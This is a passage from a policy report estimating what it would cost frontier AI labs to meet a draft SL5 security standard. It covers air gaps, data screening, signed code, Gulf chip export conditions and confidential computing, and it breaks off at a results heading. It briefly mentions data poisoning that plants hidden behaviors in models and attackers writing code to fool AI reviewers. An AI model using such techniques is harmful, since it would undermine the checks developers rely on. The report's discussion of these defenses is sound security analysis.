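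The department launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and said that other companies' models would soon follow. In June 2026, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join the platform in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on August 31, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes as months of security testing. The first version offered chat, file uploads, projects and custom chatbots, with more features to come in stages, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

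Missing features can matter more to users than a delay in getting a new model. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an unnamed official said that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems, 12 times as long. The official complained that GenAI.mil had no API (a way for other software to call the model), could not work inside an email inbox and did not let users build agents.

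The factor of 12 is one person's impression. A photograph with the same article shows military staff teaching sailors to build AI agents in July, so the official may have lacked access to a feature that others had. The platform is not air-gapped, so an air gap cannot be the cause. A developer could give its own researchers an API and agents on an isolated network.

Replacing a model on classified systems also took months. In early 2026, the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's models after a dispute over contract limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On September 10, its technology chief, Emil Michael, said about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Work on Maven, a military intelligence system, had moved months earlier. Michael blamed the department's reliance on a single model, which suggests that the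 lack of a ready alternative caused part of the delay.

| Deployment | Air gap or classified network | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o3 installed on Venado | Closed system | about 4 months from announcement |
| o3 in classified use on Venado | Classified | up to 7 months from announcement |
| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | Neither | almost 9 months from the platform's launch |
| Anthropic's models replaced at the Pentagon | Classified | over 6 months to reach 90% |

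The slowest deployment in the table was on the unclassified platform, so these delays are poor evidence of how much time an air gap adds. They may also overstate the delay for a frontier developer, which would not need to negotiate a contract to use its own model. At an SL5 lab, the newest model would start inside the air gap and reach the public later.

In another respect, these cases understate the difficulty of running a hardened research lab, because they involve finished models that staff rarely replace, while a lab needs new code and data every day. They are also small. Venado has about a quarter as many GPUs as the Beam training run used, and 0.5% as many as the gigawatt campus in the construction estimates. None of these accounts gives utilization figures or describes a frontier training run.

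### Bringing data through the gap

Researchers on ordinary networks depend on many small imports. Engineers can download a software package in seconds, look up an error message online and let a supplier log in to diagnose a fault, and AI agents can search the web for recent papers. The air gap in the draft SL5 standard rules out all of this.

Thiergart and colleagues describe a slower route for everything that comes in:

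1. The developer receives outside data in a staging area that is physically separate from its internal systems.
2. Automated screening looks for content meant to attack AI models, such as training examples that plant a hidden behavior.
3. Data that passes can enter the internal network.
4. Data that fails goes into quarantine, where people review either all of it or a sample.

The screening covers anything a model might read, including training data, prompts, code and configuration files. Training data and infrastructure code get stricter checks.

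The draft is inconsistent about how much human review it requires. Its overview keeps all data in staging until it passes both automated and human review, but the detailed rules require human review only for quarantined data. If a developer imported 10 million documents, the software flagged 0.1% of them, and each took two minutes to review, one person working full-time could review the flagged documents in about eight weeks. Reviewing all 10 million would take that person about 170 years, so only the narrower rule is practical at this scale.

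Automated screening probably uses little computing power. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per parameter as reading the same text. Using a 7-billion-parameter model to screen all the training data for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would therefore add about 2% to the arithmetic of training. A 1-billion-parameter screener would add 0.3%. Thiergart and colleagues also want developers to record which version of the software checked each item, so that they can rescan it when detection improves. Each full rescan would add the same amount of arithmetic again.

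This work could run on cheaper machines in the staging area, so it would not have to take GPUs from the enclaves. But the benefit is uncertain. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening cannot stop sophisticated attackers.

### Signed code and free experiments

The draft sets its strictest software rules for the Weight Enclaves. It requires code there to be tested and signed, and it bans interactive coding environments, which researchers commonly use to run a few lines of code, look at the result and decide what to try next.

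Signatures have to cover even the small programs that run on each GPU. This could conflict with current practice, because AI software often generates these programs while it runs, to suit the specific model and chip. A developer would have to generate and sign every version in advance or give up some speed.

Signing each program separately is also not enough, because an attacker who controls the CPU could run harmless programs in an order that leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest either having the chip's built-in software accept only approved sequences of operations, or merging many operations into larger programs and checking those as a whole. Both defenses would suit a stable inference service, which repeats the same operations, much better than research on new model designs.

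The wider SL5 Network has looser rules than the enclaves. It allows code that has not gone through full human review, as long as the code runs on confined machines with few privileges. Lower-risk models can run there too. Researchers and AI agents can also use the protected model through an API, without access to its weights.

This split preserves a good deal of research. AI agents can write and run experiments on smaller models, compare training methods and build new test tasks without waiting for a signature. The rules mainly slow work that touches the protected weights:

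- changing the code of a large training run
- fine-tuning the best model in a new way
- studying its inner workings, where each result tends to suggest a new question

A developer could speed up the last kind of work by signing a general-purpose analysis tool once, so that researchers could send it new settings instead of new code. The cap on outgoing data would still limit how much detail they got back.

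Nevo, the first author of RAND's report, made a similar argument for limiting the strictest rules to a small part of a lab. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Nevo said that most work at AI labs would not need direct access to the full weights of a frontier model. This may well be true of most employees but not of most GPUs, because the largest training runs and the best model's inference both have to run inside an enclave. Nevo also described SL5 rules as affecting only small groups, whereas the draft standard's air gap and hardened rooms cover the whole research network.

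### From waiting to idle GPUs

Waiting for approval wastes computing capacity only if GPUs stay reserved for the delayed job. If a job runs for T hours between code changes and each change takes w hours to approve, the reserved GPUs work for T out of every T + w hours. The developer then needs more hardware, by a fraction w/T, to do the same work in the same time.

| Running time between code changes | 10-minute wait | 4-hour wait | 3-day wait |
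|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours, as in debugging | 8% | 200% | 3,600% |
| 40 hours, as in a medium-sized experiment | 0.4% | 10% | 180% |
| 30 days, as in a stable training run | 0.02% | 0.6% | 10% |

Debugging inside an enclave would be wasteful, so engineers should do as much of it as possible on the wider network with a smaller model. But some faults appear only at full scale. At AWS's August 2026 price for B200s in GovCloud, 10,000 idle GPUs would cost about $129,000 per hour, so a four-hour wait to fix such a fault would cost about $515,000.

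Other jobs can use the GPUs in the meantime if their code is already signed. If such jobs filled three quarters of each four-hour wait, the overhead for the 40-hour experiment would fall from 10% to 2.5%. A lab with a long queue of approved work would therefore lose little capacity, even if the delay frustrated its researchers.

Repairs can also cause delays. The draft requires escorts for outside technicians and a log of everything they do. It also bans cameras, microphones and video calls in the protected rooms, so a technician cannot show a fault to a supplier's expert remotely, and the expert may have to travel to the site if the fault is rare. A one-day delay in repairing one server among thousands hardly matters, but a fault in shared network equipment could stop a whole training run.

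### Mirrors and automated checks

Good internal services could recover much of the lost time. One such service is a mirror, a local copy of an outside resource such as a software library, a set of manuals or part of the web. If the developer updated its mirrors daily and screening took a day, a new package would reach researchers within about two days, and everything already in the mirror would be available immediately. Scientific papers would be easy to include, since a thousand new papers per day at 2 megabytes each come to only 2 gigabytes.

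Los Alamos National Laboratory reports that most of its computing now runs on OpenCHAMI, an open-source management system. If that includes its classified machines, it is some indirect evidence that a laboratory can keep using outside software behind an air gap. The laboratory does not say how long it takes to bring updates across the air gap.

Amazon's GovCloud shows that an isolated region can offer a full set of model features. In July, AWS (2026) described a version of Claude Opus 4.8 there with an API, tool use and a context window of one million tokens. But GovCloud is not air-gapped, and customers have to accept the model's license in a linked commercial account outside it. A provider would have to rebuild that step, and any others that need an outside connection, for an air-gapped site.

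AWS also reports that government technology leaders at its 2026 summit agreed that speed and compliance are "not in tension". This is weak evidence, because AWS sells the services in question and gives no measurements. The official's finding that government systems were 12 times slower is equally weak evidence for the opposite view.

Automated checks could shorten the wait for a signature from days to minutes, which the table above suggests would remove nearly all of the overhead for longer jobs. But the draft may not allow this for the enclaves. It exempts experiments on the wider network from "the full human review process", which implies that enclave code has to go through it. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that attackers may write code designed to fool AI reviewers. Small fixes to approved code could still go through quickly if a developer let software do most of the testing and had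 people check only what changed.

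## Case reports of security conditions on data centers in the Gulf and other countries

US conditions on AI data centers in the Gulf have delayed chip deliveries and limited chip numbers more than they have slowed the chips themselves. The first chips under a May 2025 agreement took a year to reach the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and politics caused a good part of that delay. None of the published conditions required protections that noticeably slow a GPU. In July 2026, the US dropped most of the conditions for approved buyers in the UAE.

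### Power, capital and speed

Gulf states attract AI developers with cheap energy and large state investment funds. They could also build quickly, at least until this year's war with Iran. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), by Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, cites a model in which connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months in the UAE before the war and about two years in the US. A delay of about two months in getting chips would cancel that lead.

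The largest project is a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Lennart Heim of RAND estimated that it could support up to 2.5 million B200s, according to The National (2025).

The US can set conditions on data centers abroad because its export law covers NVIDIA's chips wherever they go. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which buyers need a license and what they must promise to get one. Its conditions address the risk that Chinese companies might obtain the chips or rent time on them. They also address the risk that spies might steal model weights from the site, which is the only one of the two risks that is a reason to harden a data center.

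### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have let approved operators import chips without a license for each shipment. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* gave unusually detailed security conditions for those operators:

- The operator could not have ties to the military or intelligence services of China and certain other countries.
- Anyone with unescorted access had to pass vetting, which excluded people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another country under a US arms embargo.
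- The operator could not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based in those countries.
- The rooms with servers could not have windows. The site also needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.
- The site had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and pass an outside audit every year.
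- Twice a year, the operator had to report how many chips of each type it had at each facility.
- The weights of the most advanced models had to be on devices that no other organization used.

The operator also had to limit the output of every interface with access to those weights. This requirement was much looser than the cap in the draft SL5 standard, because the limit only had to match the interface's normal use. If the weights could leak through an interface in six months or less, it had to be a narrow, well-reviewed API. For 2 terabytes of weights, that threshold is about 11 gigabytes per day. A public chatbot that sent out 1 terabyte per day could therefore have complied without slowing down, provided it used such an API.

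The diffusion rule's ban on windows and 15-minute response resemble parts of the SL5 draft, but the rule did not require radio shielding, an air gap or confidential computing (CC). Its security measures would have taken very little GPU time. The rule also required 180 days' notice before chips went to a new site, but a developer could have given notice during the 22 months of construction without delaying the project.

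The limits on use and quantity were far more restrictive. Outside a list of allied countries, operators needed permission to train the most advanced models, but they could freely run inference and fine-tune those models with up to 25% of the original training computation. An approved American company could place at most 7% of its total AI computing power in any one country off the list, such as the UAE. To fill 1 gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus, or about 500,000 B200s, it would have needed the equivalent of more than 7 million B200s worldwide.

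No operator ever had to meet these conditions, so there is no record of what compliance would have cost. On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) justified the decision by saying that the rule would burden companies, stifle innovation and offend dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The department promised a replacement but had not issued one by June 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

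### The Abu Dhabi campus and a year of waiting

Older rules still required licenses for chip sales to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Two days after withdrawing the diffusion rule, the US joined the UAE in announcing the Abu Dhabi campus and a framework for cooperation on AI (U.S. Commerce Department (2025)). G42, a state-backed Emirati AI company, leads the construction. The campus includes Stargate UAE, which G42 is building for OpenAI.

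The main security condition was about who would run the site. The UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that American companies would operate the data centers. In The National (2025), he added that the US would authorize only centers that worked with operators and cloud providers it had approved, such as Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

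David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, dismissed fears of smuggling, arguing that AI hardware is too bulky to carry off in a briefcase like diamonds. This is a fair point about server racks, which inspectors can count. It does not apply to model weights, which OpenAI carried to Los Alamos in briefcases, or to Chinese customers who rent the chips over the internet.

The framework also capped the UAE's imports at 500,000 advanced NVIDIA chips per year, with a fifth going directly to G42, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. In return, the UAE promised to invest a dollar in the US for every dollar it spent on AI infrastructure at home. This doubles the capital an Emirati investor needs for each project, but the matching money buys an asset, so it isn't overhead in the way a slower chip is.

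In April 2024, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion partnership with G42 under an assurance agreement that the US and UAE governments helped shape. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes binding standards on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, but not in enough detail to show whether the safeguards require extra hardware.

The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) dates the first big licenses under the new approach to November 19, 2025. G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's national AI company, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, NVIDIA's newest Blackwell chips. The U.S. Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the purchases conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

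| Event | Date | Months after the May 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The US licenses chips for G42 and Humain | November 2025 | 6 |
| Humain receives its first Blackwell chips | December 2025 | 7 |
| G42 proposes a system for tracking chips | February 2026 | 9 |
| G42's first batch arrives in the UAE | May 2026 | 12 |
| The US drops the license requirement for G42 | July 2026 | 14 |

Humain received chips about a month after getting its license, while G42 waited about six months. Both licenses came with security and reporting requirements, so meeting such requirements does not necessarily take six months. Just Security attributes the slow exports to several concerns in Washington, including G42's reported ties to the Chinese company Huawei. The Commerce Department also reportedly held back approval until it had pressed the UAE to deliver on its investment pledges. The war, which had shut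 down some Gulf data centers by early March, may have further delayed G42's shipment.

The licensed quantity was well below what the buyers wanted. G42 had sought 100,000 chips per year, and Humain had spoken of 600,000 over three years. The 35,000 chips were enough to fill about 100 megawatts of data center capacity, or 2% of the capacity planned for the Abu Dhabi campus.

### How G42 tracks its chips

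G42 placed its licensed chips under a set of technical and compliance rules that it calls the Regulated Technology Environment. G42 said in a statement carried by AI Spectrum India that this environment is approved under Commerce Department guidelines. The rules draw on NIST SP 800-53, the US catalog of security controls that the diffusion rule also used.

In February 2026, G42 proposed adding a "common operating picture" that would continuously show its US partners where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* reports that the system would use "cryptographic token-level tracking" instead of periodic audits. Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, called it a voluntary pilot that other large companies might copy, according to Combs's *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model'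 work* (2026).

The tracking system was unfinished when the first chips arrived. In April, the U.S. State Department's *The First U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership Interagency Working Group Meeting* (2026) called the existing environment a "gold-standard framework" but said that G42 and its partners were still exploring the common operating picture. The two governments also discussed making licensing more predictable, which suggests that uncertainty about licensing had also become a problem.

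Recording where a chip is and who uses it should take very little computing power. Signing a record for every token a model produces could add more overhead, but signing records in batches could probably avoid this.

### The July 2026 rule

On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE into an export group that includes longstanding NATO allies. The UAE's government, G42, G42's subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies and their subsidiaries can now receive AI chips without a license. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lists the American companies as Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, but does not include Anthropic.

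Several restrictions survive:

- Chips still need a license unless the company that receives them and every end user are on the approved list.
- Approved buyers remain subject to general US bans on certain uses and users, such as weapons programs and blacklisted companies.
- The government's approval does not extend to state-owned companies or government contractors.
- The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS acts. By then they are supposed to have become US companies, or else they have to apply again.

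These restrictions concern who receives the chips and for what purpose. The rule does not require guards, staff vetting, outside audits, protected storage for weights or limits on output. It also does not require an American company to operate the site, although that was Lutnick's main assurance in May 2025. G42 may keep its tracking system and security environment, but the new rule does not make them a condition of receiving chips.

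Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) emphasizes that only approved entities have access to the chips, while Just Security calls access "near-unfettered" for the UAE government and G42. Both descriptions are accurate, because the list of approved entities is short but the rule does not limit how many chips a listed company can buy.

BIS justified the change mainly by citing the UAE's military partnership with the US, including its support in the war with Iran. It also cited the UAE's commitment to prevent the diversion of sensitive technology and its promise to invest in American AI infrastructure (BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026)). BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to monitor trade.

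Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy object that the UAE seems to have made no new security commitments in return. They expect Chinese users to find it easier to rent chips there, because the export licenses had contained the limits on remote access. They also warn that weights may become harder to protect, since the US government now has less visibility into these data centers and less legal authority over them. This last concern is the most relevant to hardening, because a developer such as OpenAI can still impose its own rules on a site that hosts its models but can no longer count on a license to make the host follow them.

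Members of Congress raised similar objections. A letter from the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove (2026) said the department had provided no evidence that the risk of diversion had fallen. Another letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cited reported warnings from the department's staff and a half-billion-dollar Emirati investment in a Trump family cryptocurrency company. If that investment influenced the decision, the rule is weak evidence that officials found the old conditions unnecessary.

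Paperwork was a small part of the burden of getting a license. BIS expects about 50 fewer license applications per year, which would save applicants a total of 25 hours of work and $950. The main burden was the wait for a decision, and companies that want to join the approved list are now supposed to get an answer within 30 days.

### Damage and delay from the war

Iranian drones and missiles struck data centers in Bahrain and the UAE early in the war. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March, and Just Security reported that they were still offline more than four months later. After a ceasefire collapsed in July, missiles hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again. Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a video threatening Stargate UAE, though satellite images suggest construction there has continued.

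Operators usually plan backup capacity for the loss of only one site, but in these outages Amazon lost two neighboring sites together. A service with four equal sites needs total capacity of twice its load to survive losing two of them, which takes 50% more hardware than surviving the loss of one. A developer could avoid most of this extra hardware by spreading its backup sites across different parts of the world.

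A Just Security analysis of how the war might affect the economics of a new data center assumes a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and war insurance costing 0.5% of the capital investment per year. Under these assumptions, which the analysis describes as relatively conservative, building in the UAE would probably become less profitable than building in the US.

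Applied to the gigawatt campus in the construction estimates, with $37 billion of chips and a $16 billion site, the extra costs would be:

| Wartime cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Higher construction costs | 10% of $16 billion | $1.6 billion |
| War insurance for five years | 0.5% of $53 billion per year | $1.3 billion |
| Six-month delay with chips already bought | a tenth of their five-year life | $3.7 billion |

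The delay costs more than the higher construction costs and insurance combined, unless the developer can postpone delivery of the chips. Those two items total $2.9 billion, about as much as hardening the denser version of the campus against spies.

The war is also raising spending on physical protection and redundancy, according to Just Security, but the article gives no figure. Hardening against espionage would do little to reduce that spending, because measures such as radio shielding don't protect against missiles. The SL5 draft's requirement that a Weight Enclave fit into a single facility could even make the damage worse, since a developer that put its main enclave in the Gulf could lose all of it in one attack.

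### Keeping weights secret from the host

A developer that places its weights in someone else's data center has to worry about the host as well as outside thieves. NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal, which keeps the hardware's owner outside the protected area, is meant for this situation. Loading a model under this kind of protection works roughly as follows:

1. The developer sends the weights to the site in encrypted form and keeps the key.
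2. The machine sends back an attestation report.
3. The developer compares the report with the software it expects.
4. If they match, the developer releases the key to the protected area, where the machine decrypts the weights.

A host that copied the disks would get only encrypted data. If it seized the machine and cut the power, the unencrypted weights in the GPU's memory would be lost. The diffusion rule had required operators to plan for the seizure of chips. Encryption adds little overhead and makes a seized server less useful to whoever takes it, though it does not recover the hardware.

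NVIDIA reports that Dell and SpaceXAI already use its confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs to protect model weights on customers' premises. This shows that a developer is willing to place valuable weights on other people's hardware, but not that the protection would hold against a state. A host government controls the building and has as much time as it needs to carry out the sophisticated physical attacks that NVIDIA excludes from its threat model. NVIDIA also cautions that the technology does not by itself certify that a system meets security or privacy rules.

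Confidential computing slows training more than inference, but a developer could train at home and send only finished models abroad.

Attestation also doesn't show where a machine is. The diffusion rule suggested checking this with ping times, the time a signal takes to reach a machine and return. No signal travels faster than light, so a machine that answers a trusted server within one millisecond can be at most 150 kilometers away. The check takes almost no computing power. It can confirm that a chip is still in Abu Dhabi, but not who is using it.

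### Malaysia and France

Malaysia shows what can happen when buyers believe a condition is not enforced. Since November 2023, US rules have required a license to export advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in China, including their subsidiaries elsewhere. After the US stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, it became unclear whether this older requirement still applied. Tom's Hardware relays a claim that subsidiaries of Chinese companies acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips through this gap, and cites a Tencent subsidiary in Malaysia as an example of the kind of company involved.

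On May 31, 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that such companies need a license. Data centers that had received chips without one can keep using them until further notice, according to Hogan Lovells. The condition therefore caused these buyers almost no delay or loss of computing power, and it presumably did little to keep the chips from them.

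France is at the other extreme: it is a US ally, and the US does not require licenses to export ordinary AI chips there. MGX, an Emirati AI investor, recently increased its commitment to a data center near Paris that will serve the French AI developer Mistral. Just Security interprets this as a wish to keep options outside the American and Chinese AI industries. MGX may also have wanted to avoid the war and American licensing, but one investment is not enough evidence to tell these motives apart.

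### Delay compared with slower chips

Delays and slowdowns can both be expressed as a share of a chip's five-year life. The table compares the Gulf delays with the measured slowdowns from confidential computing on this basis, and shows how much extra hardware would make up for each over the five years.

| Cause | Working time lost | Share of five years | Extra hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC, inference with long answers | 2–4 months | 3–7% | 3–8% |
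| CC, training on one server | 7 months | 12% | 13% |
| Amazon's Gulf outage, so far | over 4 months | over 7% | over 7% |
| Wait for the G42 and Humain licenses | 6 months | 10% | 11% |
| Wait for G42's first chips | 12 months | 20% | 25% |

G42's full wait did more damage on this scale than CC would do to a training cluster in five years. But the comparison somewhat overstates the harm from licensing, because a chip that arrives late still has its working life ahead of it and the buyer hasn't yet paid for it. A finished gigawatt campus standing empty for a year would waste about $1.1 billion, compared with $8.5 billion a year for the site and its chips together. The larger loss is competitive, because newer chips and rival models will have reduced the value of whatever the late cluster produces. The loss to the world as a whole is smaller, since NVIDIA could sell the chips to someone else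 in the meantime.

Security also accounts for only part of the wait for chips. Humain's experience suggests that a buyer could start receiving chips within about a month of getting a license, and at least some of the six months before that went to bargaining over investments. The limits on quantity are easier to attribute to the government's conditions. G42's license covered about a third of the chips it wanted for one year, a far larger reduction than any measured in benchmarks of confidential computing.

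These conditions added little computing overhead partly because they required little protection. A developer that wanted SL5 protection in Abu Dhabi would have to accept slower chips, build shielded halls and limit outgoing data, as it would elsewhere. It would also face any wait for a license and the cost of insuring the site against missiles.

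## Estimates of the total as a share of frontier compute spending

Meeting the draft SL5 standard would probably raise a frontier developer's compute spending by about a fifth. The plausible range is 7% to 36%, mainly because nobody knows how many GPUs would sit idle in a research network divided by internal barriers. At Anthropic's spending rate in the third quarter of 2026, a fifth is about $8 billion per year. Planners and skeptics have published opinions about the burden but no percentage, so the estimate must start from benchmarks, usage records and construction costs.

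### What frontier developers spend

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing provides the best baseline. Sacra's market research profile, *Anthropic*, reports that the company's compute and infrastructure expense was $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $18.8 billion over the first nine months. The third-quarter figure implies an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the second quarter at $5.6 billion, so spending grew by about 75% from one quarter to the next. Part of that growth came from higher prices, since Anthropic bought about $5 billion of expensive short-term compute.

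The baseline will soon be out of date. Sacra reports that Anthropic has $69.8 billion of payments due in the 12 months after September 30. If those payments approximate next year's spending, the same 20% overhead would cost about $14 billion.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites this testimony and estimates how much hardware each developer had at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips with the same peak speed):

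| Developer | Hardware at the end of 2025 | Compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million H100-equivalents | $50 billion in 2026 |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | nearly $40 billion per year in the third quarter of 2026 |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | no comparable figure |
| Google DeepMind | slightly under half of Google's 4–5 million | no comparable figure |

Google and Meta use the same chips for cloud customers, advertising and recommendations, which makes their frontier AI budgets hard to separate.

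### Serving, experiments and final training runs

Serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026, and most of the rest went to research and development, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of what a lab might disclose, with a similarly small share for customers: 19% for customers, 64% for research on capabilities, 4% for other research, 4% for software that screens for misuse, and 7% idle.

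Final training runs take surprisingly little of the research budget. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that many "used considerably less", and notes a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply to that post points out that, since Kaplan said only "most", the strongest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

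An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million GPU-hours. A fleet of one million H100s would finish it in about three days. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $210 million, or 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter. Training ten such models a year would take less than a tenth of that fleet's time.

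Most research compute therefore goes to other work, such as experiments, failed attempts, generating training data and running models internally. There is no public figure for how much of this compute involves the best model's weights. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives two other shares of Anthropic's research compute for one week in July: 6% for safety work and 12% for research driven by AI. Neither figure is broken down by which weights the work used, and a developer would need that breakdown to size its Weight Enclaves.

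### What planners and skeptics expect

Published judgments of the burden concern staff more than hardware. RAND left its experts' dispute over output limits unresolved.

Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, expects the usual government security methods to be impractical for AI companies. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart said that dividing staff into sealed compartments, as secret US programs do, would bring "prohibitive productivity costs". Thiergart also said that clearances take too long and that few leading engineers would agree to live beside a data center in the desert.

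The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, released ten months later, avoids some of these costs. It lets engineers work from remote offices and lets the choice of building rules depend on the threat. A developer that mainly fears theft of weights and keys could follow a different subset of the rules from one that also fears sabotage or theft of algorithms. If that subset were smaller, construction would cost less.

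The Institute for Progress (IFP) gives the only dollar figure in its proposal for a national sprint to SL5. It expects full-scale SL5 facilities to need "tens of billions in funding". An ordinary one-gigawatt AI data center already costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so IFP's figure doesn't necessarily imply a large security premium. IFP doesn't say how large the facilities would be or how much of the money would pay for security, so the overhead can't be calculated from its figure.

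The same proposal argues that developing SL5 tools does not in itself slow AI progress, because developers can wait to use them. This is convincing for research on better chips and software, but less so for buildings, since a developer that wants the option of a shielded hall has to pay for much of the shielding in advance. IFP also warns that a company that invests heavily in security on its own falls behind rivals that don't, and concludes that a highly secure data center is unlikely without government support.

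Government support could offset a good part of the construction cost. Thiergart suggests rewarding developers that reach a high security level with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations. Epoch AI estimates that running a one-gigawatt data center costs about $0.9 billion per year, so cutting that by a third would save $0.3 billion per year. Based on the construction estimates, hardening the same site would cost $2.7–6.8 billion, or $0.2–0.5 billion per year over 15 years.

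Skeptics expect the worst losses among researchers. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. By one count, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers originally come from China, and many of them might never complete a government background check. Losses like these could cripple a lab without slowing its GPUs. They would affect compute costs only if too few people remained to keep the GPUs doing useful work.

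Nevo expects the strictest rules to affect only small groups, but said that nobody has a reliable way to stop attackers from extracting the weights of an AI system connected to the internet. These views suggest that security would have a moderate cost for a lab that keeps its best model internal, but would be a much harder problem for one that sells access to it.

### Inputs for a calculation

Overheads on the same machines multiply. If confidential computing (CC) adds 3% to the cost of inference, lost pooling adds 2% and hardened buildings add 3%, the total is 1.03 × 1.02 × 1.03 − 1, or 8%. If they add 13%, 23% and 8%, the total is 50%. These totals apply only if every GPU bears all three costs. The draft standard treats parts of a fleet differently, so the fleet's total is the average of each part's combined overhead, weighted by its share of spending.

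A developer following the draft would have four parts:

- **Serving customers, 30% of spending.** This stays outside the air gap, so it needs no hardening under the draft. It still loses the benefit of sharing machines with research.
- **Experiments on the wider SL5 Network, 35%.** These machines need hardened buildings but not necessarily confidential computing.
- **Running protected models in Weight Enclaves, 25%.** This covers internal AI agents and the inference that reinforcement learning requires.
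- **Training protected models in Weight Enclaves, 10%.**

The 30% is slightly below the upper limit in Anthropic's filing. The even split of the remaining 70% between enclaves and experiments is an assumption. There is more support for assigning most of the enclaves' compute to inference, because final training runs are small and the Beam team's reinforcement learning run used at least 80% of its GPUs for inference.

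The serving share also assumes that the developer only offers customers models it is willing to protect less strictly. If the developer sold access to its best model from ordinary data centers, a thief could steal the weights there without attacking the enclaves.

The construction estimates put hardened buildings at 2–5% of a campus's yearly cost, assuming chips make up 70% of its capital cost. Epoch AI's figures give a slightly higher range. Epoch AI attributes 60% of a data center's total cost of ownership to servers. If servers also make up 60% of the $38 billion up-front cost and last five years, while the site lasts 15, the yearly cost is about $6.5 billion including operations. Hardening would then add 3–7% to that yearly cost.

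| Overhead | Low | Middle | High | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC, inference | 3% | 8% | 17% | Benchmarks with patched software; the high figure is for short answers |
| CC, training | 13% | 24% | 39% | One server, then two calculated cases with traffic between servers |
| Wall between enclaves and experiments | 2% | 5% | 18% | Square-root rule, Beam's run, DeepSeek's records |
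| Hardened buildings | 3% | 5% | 7% | Army Corps factors and Epoch AI's data center cost |
| Separate cluster for customers | 6% | 23% | 23% | DeepSeek's daily peak |

The 23% figure for the customer cluster is the difference between DeepSeek's peak and average use, as a share of the average (it is 18% of the peak). The low estimate assumes that flexible work outside the air gap fills three quarters of that difference.

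The estimates for the wall between enclaves and experiments have the weakest evidence. The 2% comes from a formula for many small, independent jobs, and the 5% and 18% come from walls in other places. No developer has published a figure for this wall.

All the CC benchmarks used NVIDIA GPUs, but according to Forlini, Anthropic also runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and AMD's GPUs. The overhead on those chips could be higher or lower, or the necessary protection might not exist.

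### The result

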